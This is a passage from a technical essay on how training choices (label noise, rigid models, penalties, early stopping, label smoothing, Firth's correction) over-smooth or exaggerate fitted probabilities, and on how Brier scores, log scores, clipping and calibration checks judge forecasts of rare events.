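A flexible model fitted to these labels learns q, because q is the true frequency of the label. A true probability of 0.001 becomes 0.021, and 0.999 becomes 0.979. This is the shrinkage formula from the background section with a centre of 1/2 and λ = 0.04, so the predicted classes stay the same.

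The error is small in absolute terms but large relative to the probability of a rare event. Among 10,000 cases with a true probability of 0.001, we expect 10 events, but about 200 more cases are mislabeled as events.

Test data from the same source would hide the problem. On the noisy labels, a forecast of 0.021 has an expected log loss of 0.102, while the correct forecast of 0.001 has an expected log loss of 0.146. An analyst would therefore prefer the over-smoothed model. The log score would be working as it should, since it rewards forecasting the true probability of the recorded label.

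Label errors in only one direction have a different effect. If inspectors miss 20% of events but never report one that didn't happen, the model learns 0.8η instead of η. Its estimates are too low everywhere, and the absolute error is largest for the most probable events.

### A model that is too rigid

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds, logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), change linearly with an input. When the true log-odds do not, the fitted line can only approximate them.

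Consider four equally common groups of cases, with x equal to −3, −1, 1 and 3. The true probability is 0.95 for both positive values and 0.05 for both negative ones. The model is logit(q) = bx, so the analyst can choose only the slope b. The groups mirror each other, which means that the positive half is enough for finding the best slope. The expected log loss is lowest where

1 × (0.95 − q₁) + 3 × (0.95 − q₃) = 0

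where q₁ and q₃ are the fitted probabilities at x = 1 and x = 3. The solution is b = 1.57. At x = 1 the model falls short of the truth by 0.123, and at x = 3 it exceeds the truth by 0.041, which counts three times. Minimising the expected squared error instead gives b = 2.93:

| | Probability at x = 1 | Probability at x = 3 | Accuracy | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
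| True probabilities | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| Fitted by log loss | 0.83 | 0.991 | 95% | 0.256 | 0.0559 |
| Fitted by squared error | 0.95 | 0.9998 | 95% | 0.319 | 0.0487 |

All three rows have the same accuracy, and each fitted model does better than the other on the score it was fitted to minimise. The log-loss fit gives probabilities that are over-smoothed at x = 1 and too extreme at x = 3. For 1,000 cases at each value, it predicts 173 exceptions at x = 1 and 9 at x = 3, but the true number is 50 at both.

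Minimizing the two scores gives different slopes because the log score puts more weight on extreme thresholds. Giving 0.9998 when the truth is 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, so minimizing squared error gives a slope that is right at x = 1 despite that error at x = 3. With the same slope, the log penalty for each exception at x = 3 would be 8.8, and exceptions make up 5% of those cases. Minimizing log loss therefore gives a smaller slope, which makes the estimates at x = 1 too low. Adding a term in x³ to the model would let both methods reach 0.95 in both groups.

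Buja and colleagues recreate an example of the same problem from the statisticians Hand and Vinciotti. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The true probability depends only on a point's direction from the corner where both inputs are zero, and it rises like a spiral staircase from 0 along one edge at that corner to 1 along the other. Points with the same true probability therefore lie on a straight line out of the corner, and the lines for different probabilities, such as 30% and 50%, fan out. In logistic regression such lines are always parallel. When the model was fitted to 4,000 simulated cases, its 30% line was roughly parallel to the true 50% line.

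With unlimited data, the best logistic fit is about logit(q) = 3.11(x₂ − x₁). The points (0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0.5) lie in the same direction from the origin, so both have a true probability of about 30%, but the model gives the first 42% and the second 17%. A rigid model fitted by log-likelihood can therefore over-smooth some cases and exaggerate others that have the same true probability.

### Penalties, early stopping and label smoothing

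Analysts often limit how closely a model fits a small sample, because a model that fits too closely predicts new cases badly. If x is 1 or −1 in each of 20 cases and the outcome agrees with the sign of x in 19 of them, fitting the model logit(q) = bx by maximum likelihood gives a 95% probability of a positive outcome at x = 1.

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients. If the analyst adds b²/2 to the total log loss, the best slope b satisfies 20(0.95 − q) = b, and the fitted probability q falls from 95% to 86%. With 2,000 cases and the same proportions, the same penalty gives 94.9%. The effect of a fixed penalty therefore shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the effects of wrong labels or a rigid model.

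Early stopping works in a similar way. Gradient descent, the usual method for fitting large models, improves the slope in small steps, starting here from b = 0, which gives everyone a probability of 1/2. With a step size of 1 in the same example, the probability at x = 1 is 81% after five steps and 88% after ten, and it approaches 95% with more steps. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that stopping after t steps of size s resembles a ridge penalty of strength 1/(st). The overall size of the coefficients differs between the two methods by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. In the example, ten steps give a slope of 1.97 and the matching penalty gives 1.43.

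Label smoothing changes the outcomes instead of the coefficients. With K classes, the usual target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing multiplies these values by 1 − ε and adds ε/K to each. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a flexible model learns 0.9η + 0.05 when the true probability is η, so a true probability of 0.001 becomes about 0.051. The model would learn the same probabilities from ordinary targets if 5% of the labels were wrong at random. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) equivalently describes label smoothing as minimising ordinary log loss plus a penalty for departing from equal probabilities.

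People use label smoothing because many models would otherwise be overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that language models became more overconfident in every language tested after instruction-tuning, and considered label smoothing as a remedy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also supports using it for instruction-tuned models, but reports problems in models with large vocabularies. Some smoothing can bring an overconfident model's probabilities closer to the truth, and they become over-smoothed only if it more than corrects the overconfidence.

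### Firth's correction and rare events

Medical researchers with few cases often use a penalty proposed by David Firth. It removes most of the small-sample bias in logistic regression coefficients and keeps them finite even when an input perfectly separates events from non-events. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) examines how the penalty affects the predicted probabilities.

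In a simple example, the event happens in 5 of 100 people without a risk factor and in 1 of 5 people with it. Maximum likelihood gives probabilities of 5% and 20%. Here, Firth's method is equivalent to adding 0.5 to the number of people with the event and the number without it in each group, which gives 5.5/101 and 1.5/6, or 5.4% and 25%. The average probability over all 105 people rises from 5.7% to 6.4%, which overstates the number of events by about 12%.

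With more inputs, the method behaves as if the data contained extra cases, half of them events. For k events among N people and p inputs, the average probability is roughly

(k + (p + 1)/2)/(N + p + 1)

For 25 events among 500 people and ten inputs, this is 30.5/511, or 5.97%, which is 19.4% higher than the observed frequency of 5%. Puhr and colleagues found the same 19.4% overstatement in simulations of this size in which none of the inputs had any effect.

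There are two proposed repairs to Firth's method. The first keeps Firth's coefficients but refits the intercept so that the average predicted probability matches the observed frequency. The second adds the imaginary cases explicitly, with an extra input that marks them as imaginary, so the model can give them a different event rate. In the small example, the first repair gives probabilities of 4.9% and 22.8%, and the second gives 5.2% and 16.8%.

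As Puhr and colleagues point out, the average fitted probability in ordinary logistic regression with an intercept always equals the observed frequency, so the fitted probabilities cannot be too low on average. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, an influential paper by the political scientists King and Zeng (2001), seems to suggest otherwise. It warned that logistic regression "can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". One of its data sets contained 303,814 observations of pairs of countries in a given year, of which only 1,042 were at war.

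A model with only an intercept helps reconcile the two. It gives everyone the probability k/n, where k is the number of events among n cases, and this is right on average over many samples. Its log-odds, ln(k/(n − k)), are too low on average, because they fall further when k comes out low by chance than they rise when k comes out high by the same amount. King and Zeng's approximation for the bias in the intercept is

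(π − 0.5)/(nπ(1 − π))

where π is the average probability. With a probability of 1% and 1,000 cases, the bias is −0.05. Removing it raises a typical estimate from 1% to 1.05%, so the log-odds are now right on average and the probability is about 5% too high. No estimate here can be unbiased on both scales.

King and Zeng then recommend averaging over the uncertainty in the coefficients, as in the example of the untested component, which increases the estimate a second time. In the intercept-only model, this raises it to about 1.10%. Puhr and colleagues show that the average overstatement is always twice that of Firth's method. King and Zeng knew their estimate was biased but preferred it because its typical error was smaller in their simulations.

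The simulations by Puhr and colleagues do not support that preference. These are results for samples of 500 people with an event rate of 5% and ten inputs of moderate effect:

| | Average overstatement (percentage points) | Typical error (percentage points) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| Firth | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.41 |
| Firth, refitted intercept | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.48 |
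| Firth, marked imaginary cases | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| King and Zeng | 1.7 | 4.8 | 0.39 |
| Ridge | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.28 |

The typical error is the root mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The calibration slope is the factor that would scale differences in the predicted log-odds to match the real differences between people. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

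King and Zeng's method did worst here and in almost all the other settings. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each team measured error. King and Zeng compared the methods at fixed values of their single input, and their method gained mainly at the high values, where events are more common. Puhr and colleagues averaged over simulated people, most of whom are at low risk, and an upward correction mostly adds error for low-risk people.

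Firth's method made the probabilities too high on average and too spread out. Its pull toward 1/2 raises the estimated risks overall when events are rare, but does little to reduce exaggerated differences between people. Only ridge regression over-smoothed the probabilities, in the sense of spreading them too little. It strongly overestimated small risks and underestimated large ones, yet its typical error was the smallest in this setting and in nearly all the others. With so few events, it can be reasonable to accept over-smoothing in exchange for more stable estimates, although it does the most harm to anyone who needs the risk of a particular high-risk patient.

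### Language models as smoothed distributions

A language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each step, and most of those words would make no sense in context. When a program writes text by drawing words at random with these probabilities, the result can drift into nonsense. Developers therefore often use truncation, which sets the least probable words to zero before each draw. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why this helps by treating the model's probabilities as a mixture:

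learned probability = (1 − s) × true probability + s × a nearly uniform probability

Suppose s is 1% and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Each impossible word gets a probability of about 0.0000002, and a word with a true probability of 60% gets 59.4%. The uniform part doesn't change the order of the words, so the model's best guess stays the same. But on average one sampled word in 100 comes from the uniform part, and a 100-word passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

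The mixture is an assumption, which Hewitt and colleagues call "idealized". They justify it using the log score, which gives an infinite penalty when a word assigned zero probability appears. A model that can't identify exactly which words are impossible therefore has to give every word a little probability. They suggest that training practice adds to this, because developers often use each piece of text only once, so the model keeps encountering new sentences. They also assume that s is smaller where many different words could come next, and describe this as probably their weakest assumption.

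Their evidence comes from text that four versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced with and without truncation. For the largest version, truncation raised an automatic measure of similarity to human writing from 0.88 to about 0.94. When people compared long documents, they preferred those produced with a truncation rule based on the mixture to those produced with a popular older rule, by 53% to 40%. We would expect these results if GPT-2 gave too much probability to unlikely words, but they do not measure the probabilities and cannot show that the excess is spread evenly.

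In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the true probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sentences. The new models underestimated the probabilities of the test sentences, especially the rare ones, and overestimated those of ill-formed sentences made by altering real ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

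Part of this result was inevitable, because the average gap between the true log-probability and the model's, over sentences drawn from the language, is the model's excess log score, which is positive for any imperfect model. The more informative finding is that ill-formed sentences gained probability, as the mixture predicts. The mixture also fits the larger error for rare sentences, at least roughly, because long sentences tend to be rarer and lose a larger share of their probability. If s is 1%, a sentence of 20 ordinary words loses about 18% of its probability and a sentence of 100 words loses about 63%.

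A rigid output layer could produce similar errors. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for each word. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the model cannot produce every possible combination of probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) shows that this could explain why truncation works, without assuming a uniform mixture. If a model never understates a word's log-probability by more than δ, it cannot overstate any word's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ). With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 1%, so dropping every word the model puts below 1% would remove all the words whose true probability is zero, along with some good ones. Finlayson and colleagues think the overestimates probably have many sources.

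The evidence on larger models is mixed. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), there is strong evidence that language models trained only by maximum likelihood are usually well calibrated when predicting the next token. This limits how large s can be, but it does not rule out a small excess of probability spread over tens of thousands of unlikely words. Such an excess would barely affect a multiple-choice test with four options.

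*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) used a test that is more sensitive to such errors, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. It compares a model's average log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its expected log loss on text it generates. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated. Even large models still accumulated errors in the text they generated, and earlier work had found that the entropy per word rises as the generated text gets longer. Further training to follow instructions lowered the entropy but worsened the log loss on human text, and the largest models then had too little entropy. The smoothing model is therefore a better description of models trained only to predict text than of the instruction-tuned models that most people use.

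### When the same training makes probabilities too extreme

Return to the 20 cases with x equal to 1 or −1, but suppose the outcome agrees with the sign of x in all of them. If the true probability is 95%, this happens in 36% of samples. Every increase in the slope b now raises the likelihood, so there is no best value, and gradient descent keeps increasing the slope for as long as it runs:

| Steps | Probability at x = 1 |
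|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The same training on the same data produces probabilities that are over-smoothed after 10 steps, about right after 20 and over-extreme after 1,000. The predicted classes don't change after the first step.

Statisticians call such data separable, because a boundary can separate all the events from all the non-events. With one input this happens by chance, but with more inputs than cases it is nearly certain, even if the outcomes are partly random. Wu and colleagues proved that if gradient descent for logistic regression continues indefinitely in this situation, the log loss on new cases grows without limit and the estimated probabilities never approach the true ones. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the estimates do approach the true probabilities as the sample grows. Their proof uses the true coefficients to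 set the stopping time. Those are unknown in practice, so the proof shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it.

Boosted trees and large neural networks can also separate their training data, which is why long training made their probabilities extreme. Label smoothing keeps the probabilities from moving ever closer to 0 or 1, because with a target of 0.95 the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.95. A ridge penalty also prevents this by keeping the coefficients finite.

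Fitted probabilities can be too extreme even when the data are not separable. In the simulations by Puhr and colleagues, at most 4 of the 1,000 samples in any setting were separable. Yet with an event rate of 5% and moderate effects, the calibration slope for maximum likelihood was 0.43 with 500 people and 0.86 with 3,000. The smaller samples had only about 25 events for fitting ten coefficients, so maximum likelihood fitted many chance patterns as if they were real differences in risk.

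## What the Brier and log scores show near 0 and 1

In the four-group example, fitting by log loss and by squared error gave different slopes. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. The Brier and log scores are especially likely to do so when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

### Tenfold errors at a probability of 0.001

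*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares the two scores at a true probability of 0.001. In the days before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near where it struck was also about 0.001.

Let the true probability be η and the forecast rη, so that r is the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low. The excess Brier score is the squared distance between them:

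(rη − η)² = η²(r − 1)²

The excess log score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes

−η ln r + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − rη))

For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x. If η and rη are both small, the second term is therefore about rη − η, and

excess log score ≈ η(r − 1 − ln r)

With η = 0.001, a forecast ten times too high and one ten times too low have these expected costs:

| | Forecast of 0.01 | Forecast of 0.0001 |
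|---|---|---|
| Excess log score | 0.0067 | 0.0014 |
| As a share of the true probability's own log score | 85% | 18% |
| Excess Brier score | 0.000081 | 0.0000008 |
| As a share of the true probability's own Brier score | 8% | 0.08% |

Either error barely changes the Brier score. The tenfold overstatement adds 0.000081, the same as a forecast of 50.9% when the truth is 50%. For a given factor r, the excess log score shrinks in proportion to η as events get rarer, but the excess Brier score shrinks in proportion to η². In a Brier score averaged over many kinds of cases, small errors about common events can therefore outweigh errors about rare ones.

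Even the log score penalizes the tenfold overstatement more than the tenfold understatement. Suppose there is one event in 1,000 cases. Compared with always forecasting 0.001, always forecasting 0.01 raises the penalty by about 0.009 on each of the 999 non-events, or 9.0 in total, and lowers it by 2.3 on the event, for a net increase of 6.7. Always forecasting 0.0001 lowers the total penalty on the non-events by 0.9 and raises the penalty on the event by 2.3, for a net increase of 1.4.

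The same holds for any factor r above 1, because the difference between the two penalties is about η(r − 1/r − 2 ln r), which is always positive. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove the corresponding result for Poisson distributions, which often describe counts of rare events. For a Poisson distribution with mean η, the formula η(r − 1 − ln r) is exact.

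However, the log penalty has no upper limit as the forecast approaches 0, whereas the excess Brier score of an understatement cannot exceed η², here 0.000001. The log penalty grows slowly at first, so a forecast would have to fall to about one in two million before its expected log penalty matched that of the 0.01 forecast.

Near 0, the log score gives the lower of two forecasts a better score when their errors are equal as ratios, but the higher one a better score when their errors are equal in percentage points. If the true probability is 0.001, forecasts of 0.0019 and 0.0001 are both wrong by 0.0009, so their excess Brier scores are equal, but their excess log scores are 0.00026 and 0.0014. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, of two forecasts with equal and opposite errors, the more moderate one gets the better log score, which here is 0.0019.

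### How the rankings come apart

For a single yes-or-no event, the forecast that gave more probability to what happened always does better on both scores. The two scores can rank forecasts differently when averaged over events and non-events.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson gives an example in which an event has a probability of 1/1,000, one forecaster always says 0 and another always says 1/400. Their expected Brier scores exceed that of a forecast of 1/1,000 by 0.000001 and 0.00000225, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better score. Under the log score, that forecaster's expected penalty is infinite, while the other's excess is only about 0.0006. Serafini and colleagues note that when the true probability is below 1/2, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

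The example also works if the first forecaster says 0.0001 instead of zero. That forecast still gets a better Brier score than 1/400 but a worse log score.

Jewson considers the Brier score's ranking clearly wrong and recommends using the likelihood instead, but acknowledges that the argument rests on intuition. However, which forecast does more harm depends on the user's threshold. The forecast of 1/400 misleads people with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.0025, while the forecast of 0 misleads those with thresholds below 0.001. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes the forecast of 1/400 more because that forecast misleads users over a wider range. The log score weights thresholds near 0 so heavily that it penalizes the forecast of 0 more.

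The choice of score also changes rankings in real competitions. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored forecasts of Covid-19 deaths using the log score and the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores for the events "at most x deaths" over all values of x. The same combined forecast came first under both, but one team was sixth under the log score and second under the other. Teams with relatively spread-out forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the continuous ranked probability score.

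The choice between the two scores can matter much less when forecasts are moderate. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) examined five years of exams from a Stanford course, in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers. The exams used the log score, but rescoring them with the quadratic score, another form of the Brier score, ranked the students almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991. However, the students knew how they would be graded, so they had a strong reason to avoid probabilities of zero. If they hadn't known, they might have given more extreme answers, and the rankings might have differed more.

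### The argument over an unlimited penalty

The economist Reinhard Selten argued for the Brier score in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), where he showed that it is the only score, apart from changes of scale, with four desirable properties. Bickel describes one of them, neutrality, as the requirement that if two theories give different probabilities, the expected loss from using the wrong one should be the same whichever theory is true.

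The log score is not neutral. Stating 0.01 when the true probability is 0.001 raises the expected penalty by 0.0067, while stating 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 raises it by 0.0141. Under the Brier score, either error raises the expected penalty by 0.000081. Whether neutrality is desirable depends on the use. An engineer may have good reason to treat underestimating the risk of a dam failure as worse than overestimating it by the same amount.

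Selten also objected that the log score is hypersensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, though the modellers may have had no real basis for choosing between the two. If the event happens, the penalties are 13.8 and 27.6. In a test of 1,000 cases, this single event separates the models' average scores by 0.014, about twice the expected increase in penalty from stating 0.01 instead of 0.001 in every case.

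Defenders of the log score reply that a forecast of zero means the event cannot happen, so a single occurrence proves the forecast wrong. According to Buchweitz and colleagues' summary of this view, the unlimited penalty encourages forecasters to assess every possible event carefully, however unlikely.

Bayes' theorem supports this reply. Suppose we start with equal confidence in two models. After seeing the outcomes, the odds in favour of the first model are e^D, where D is the amount by which its total log penalty is lower. A difference of 2.3 means odds of about ten to one. A model that gave zero probability to something that happened loses all its weight, however good its earlier record. Bickel notes that only the log score is consistent with this way of updating the weights given to different forecasters. The argument is strongest when forecasters mean their stated probabilities literally.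 A person who enters 0% on a forecasting website may only mean "less than half a percent".

Another defence of the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. With three or more possible outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability. Suppose one student gives the right answer 50% and a single wrong answer the other 50%, while another gives the right answer 45% and two wrong answers 27.5% each. On Brier's original scale, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.45, so the second does better despite giving the right answer less probability.

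Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that the log score is the only smooth proper score that is local when there are more than two outcomes. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. But locality can't settle the argument for yes-or-no events, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

The economist Daniel Friedman proposed a different requirement, that a score should always rank the forecast closer to the truth higher, by some measure of distance. The Brier score does this with ordinary distance, and Friedman conjectured that the log score does not do it with any distance measure. According to Bickel, Robert Nau replied that the requirement is hard to justify. In Jewson's example, with ordinary distance, it ranks a forecast of 0 above one of 0.0025 because 0 is closer to the true probability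 of 0.001.

Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, objects that with three or more classes, both scores can rate a wrong classification better than a right one. For example, on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, a forecast of 34% for the right class and 33% for each of two others scores 0.653, while a forecast of 49% for the right class and 51% for a wrong one scores 0.520. An extra penalty for misclassification can prevent this, but Ahmadian notes that a larger penalty moves the measure closer to counting errors.

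*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice of score as a value judgment about where precision matters. It recommends the log score for forecasts of extreme weather and the quadratic score for political forecasts used to find close races. Serafini and colleagues similarly suggest the log score for earthquake alarms, where overconfidence may put lives at risk. These recommendations are more useful than a general ranking of the two scores, because we can't work out from a score's mathematical properties which decisions people will make with the forecasts.

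### What clipping does to a comparison

Many analysts, including those in the bridge and boosting studies, avoid infinite log penalties by clipping, which means raising any probability below a chosen floor to that floor and capping probabilities near 1 in the same way. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) chose the Brier score partly to avoid clipping, because forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 were not uncommon in its data and choosing one adjustment over another was difficult to justify.

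The floor can decide which model wins. Suppose an event happens in 10 of 1,000 cases. Model A always gives it a probability of 0 and model B always gives 5%:

| Floor | Log loss of model A | Log loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 0.081 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.276 | 0.081 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.138 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

If the floor on the forecasts is low enough, model B scores better, and the size of its lead depends mostly on the floor. With a floor of 0.001, model A scores better. A floor of 0.01 changes model A's forecast to the observed frequency, so the analyst who chose the floor has supplied the information that the model lacked. A floor of 0.05 makes the two models' forecasts identical.

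Clipping also removes differences below the floor from the score, and the score no longer reflects the needs of users whose thresholds are below the floor or above the matching ceiling. An analyst who has to clip should therefore report the floor and check whether other reasonable values change the ranking. It is even better for forecasters to set their own minimum before seeing the outcomes, because the minimum is then part of the forecast being tested.

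### Misreadings of the Brier score

The Brier score is always finite, but its values are easy to misread. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, describes five common mistakes in medical research. One is to assume that a perfect model would score 0. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a forecast of exactly 10% still has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A score of exactly 0 requires every forecast to be 0 or 1 and correct, so it more likely indicates overfitting or an error in the analysis than a perfect model.

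Another mistake is to compare Brier scores between populations. Hoessly fitted two models to data from a US health survey, one for osteoporosis (7% of people) and one for smoking (26.3%), then simulated new outcomes, treating the fitted probabilities as the true ones. The true probabilities had a Brier score of 0.054 for osteoporosis and 0.168 for smoking. Adding 10 percentage points to everyone's osteoporosis risk raised the osteoporosis score to 0.064. These forecasts imply about 170 cases per 1,000 people instead of 70, yet they score far better than the true probabilities for smoking.

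The score is low because osteoporosis is uncommon. Forecasting the base rate ȳ for everyone gives a Brier score of ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is close to zero when the event is rare. For an event that happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecast of 0 for everyone scores 0.001. Such a score may look excellent if there is no reference value to compare it with.

The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures the improvement over the base-rate forecast:

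skill = 1 − (model's score)/(base-rate forecast's score)

A skill of 0 means no improvement and 100% means a score of zero. Hoessly's figures imply the following:

| | Brier score | Base-rate forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis, true probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 17% |
| Osteoporosis, 10 points too high | 0.064 | 0.065 | 2% |
| Smoking, true probabilities | 0.168 | 0.194 | 13% |

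The skill score shows that the biased model is hardly better than giving everyone the same probability. Even a perfect model using the same inputs would be expected to have a skill of only 17% for osteoporosis, because the inputs don't determine who has the disease. Low skill can therefore mean either a poor model or an event that is hard to predict.

True probabilities can also score worse than the observed base rate by chance. This happened in 6% of the simulations when Hoessly simulated 300 people with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 20%. The base-rate forecast has an unfair advantage here because it uses the frequency in the test data, which nobody knows in advance.

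A low Brier score doesn't mean that forecasts are well calibrated either. Hoessly compared two sets of forecasts for true risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. One set was always 10 percentage points too high, and the other was 10 points too high or too low at random. Both had a median score of 0.176, although only the first set was too high on average. *How to evaluate probabilistic prediction models* (Hoessly and Parry, 2026) gives further guidance on interpreting the main performance measures.

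Skill scores don't make the Brier score more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. On a given data set, they divide every model's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. If everyone's true probability is 0.001, a forecast of 0.0001 has a Brier skill of about −0.08%, which is easy to overlook. The same calculation with log scores gives −18%.

Some other scores that compare forecasts with a reference are not proper. Earthquake researchers have used a gambling score, in which forecasters stake their probabilities and share the pool according to the outcome. Serafini and colleagues show that this score can reward false forecasts when each model is scored separately against the same reference model. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference model's forecast is 0.004, a forecast of 0 has a higher expected reward than a forecast of 0.001.

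Changing the scale can also affect how people read a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced a rescaled Brier score called the Brier Index. Switching to the index moved the institute's projection of when language models would match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, from March to May 2027. The institute attributes the shift to its method of extrapolation. The interval around each date was about two years wide, so the shift made little practical difference.

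### Scores for a range of thresholds

The full Brier score can also favour the wrong model because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. In 2017, Melissa Assel and colleagues criticised it for this reason, arguing that medical decisions often involve only a narrow range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. Flores and colleagues respond with a Brier score limited to a range from a to b. It requires three steps:

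1. Clip every forecast to the range, so that values below a become a and values above b become b.
2. Compute the Brier score of the clipped forecasts.
3. Subtract the score that the outcomes themselves would get if clipped in the same way and used as forecasts.

Dividing the result by 2(b − a) gives the average loss from decisions for users whose thresholds are spread evenly over the range. (Flores and colleagues divide by b − a, which doubles this average but doesn't change any rankings.) The same steps work for the log score, with thresholds spread evenly on the log-odds scale. The penalty then has an upper limit, which for a range from 0.001 to 0.1 is ln 100, or about 4.6, when the event happens.

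Here the clipping range comes from the decisions, not from the need to avoid infinite scores. Using one of Assel's examples, Flores and colleagues compared a yes-or-no test with a well-calibrated model that gave a range of probabilities. The test had the better full Brier score, but the model did better over the medically relevant thresholds.

A badly chosen range of thresholds can hide serious errors. In the earlier example, the true probability is 0.001 and the forecasts are 0.01 and 0.0001. If the thresholds run from 0.002 to 0.005, only the forecast of 0.01 leads to wrong decisions, so the score penalises only that forecast. If they run from 0.0002 to 0.0005, the score penalises only the forecast of 0.0001. If they run from 0.05 to 0.2, it penalises neither forecast.

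A score limited to thresholds from 5% to 20% therefore can't distinguish a model that gives a patient a 4% risk from one that gives 0.01%. If a hospital later introduces a cheap test worth offering at a 1% risk, the earlier scores don't show which model is better for that decision. A developer who selects models by such a score also has no incentive to get probabilities outside the range right. A wider range reduces this danger but includes some irrelevant thresholds again, so it makes sense to report the full score as well.

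Another option is to give some thresholds more weight without ignoring the rest. The statistician David Hand suggested weights proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the threshold. These weights are highest at c = 0.5. Other researchers have proposed weights that peak elsewhere, such as a Beta(2, 8) distribution, which peaks at 0.125. Both weightings give some weight to every interval of thresholds, so the resulting scores are strictly proper.

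Small probabilities can still count for too little under these weights. Thresholds below 1% get 1% of the total weight in the Brier score, but only about 0.03% under Hand's weights and 0.3% under Beta(2, 8). Flores and colleagues also object that experts would have to specify how widely the weights should spread around the peak, which is harder than naming a lowest and highest plausible threshold.

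An analyst who cares most about rare events might instead multiply the log penalty by ten whenever the event happens, but that would make the score improper. If the true probability were 0.001, forecasters would get the lowest expected penalty by forecasting 0.0099, which overstates the risk almost tenfold.

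## Calibration checks and what they miss

A Brier or log score measures the total error in a set of forecasts, but not its direction. A calibration check can show whether forecasts were too high, too low, too moderate or too extreme, but it can miss large errors.

### Reading over-smoothing from a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. The analyst groups cases with similar forecasts and draws one point for each group. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

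Suppose events given 30% happen 10% of the time and events given 70% happen 90% of the time. The first point is below the diagonal and the second is above it, so the line through them is steeper than the diagonal, with a slope of 2. Over-smoothed forecasts produce this pattern because outcomes differ more between groups than the forecasts do. Over-extreme forecasts produce a line flatter than the diagonal.

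The line crosses the diagonal at the value the probabilities were shrunk toward, here 1/2. In the background section's example of a disease with a base rate of 2%, shrinking halfway to the base rate puts the crossing at 2% and both points in the bottom left corner, where they are easy to overlook. Shrinking halfway to 1/2 puts both points far below the diagonal. Of the people given a probability of 25.5%, 1% have the disease, and of those given 35.5%, 21% have it. The line through these two points again has a slope of 2, although the pattern looks at first sight like simple overestimation.

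### The calibration slope

Medical researchers often summarise the diagram by fitting a line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

One calibration check fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the forecast alone, as *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* does. If the forecasts are calibrated, the intercept a is 0 and the coefficient b, called the calibration slope, is 1. The slope is above 1 when the forecasts are too moderate and below 1 when they are too extreme.

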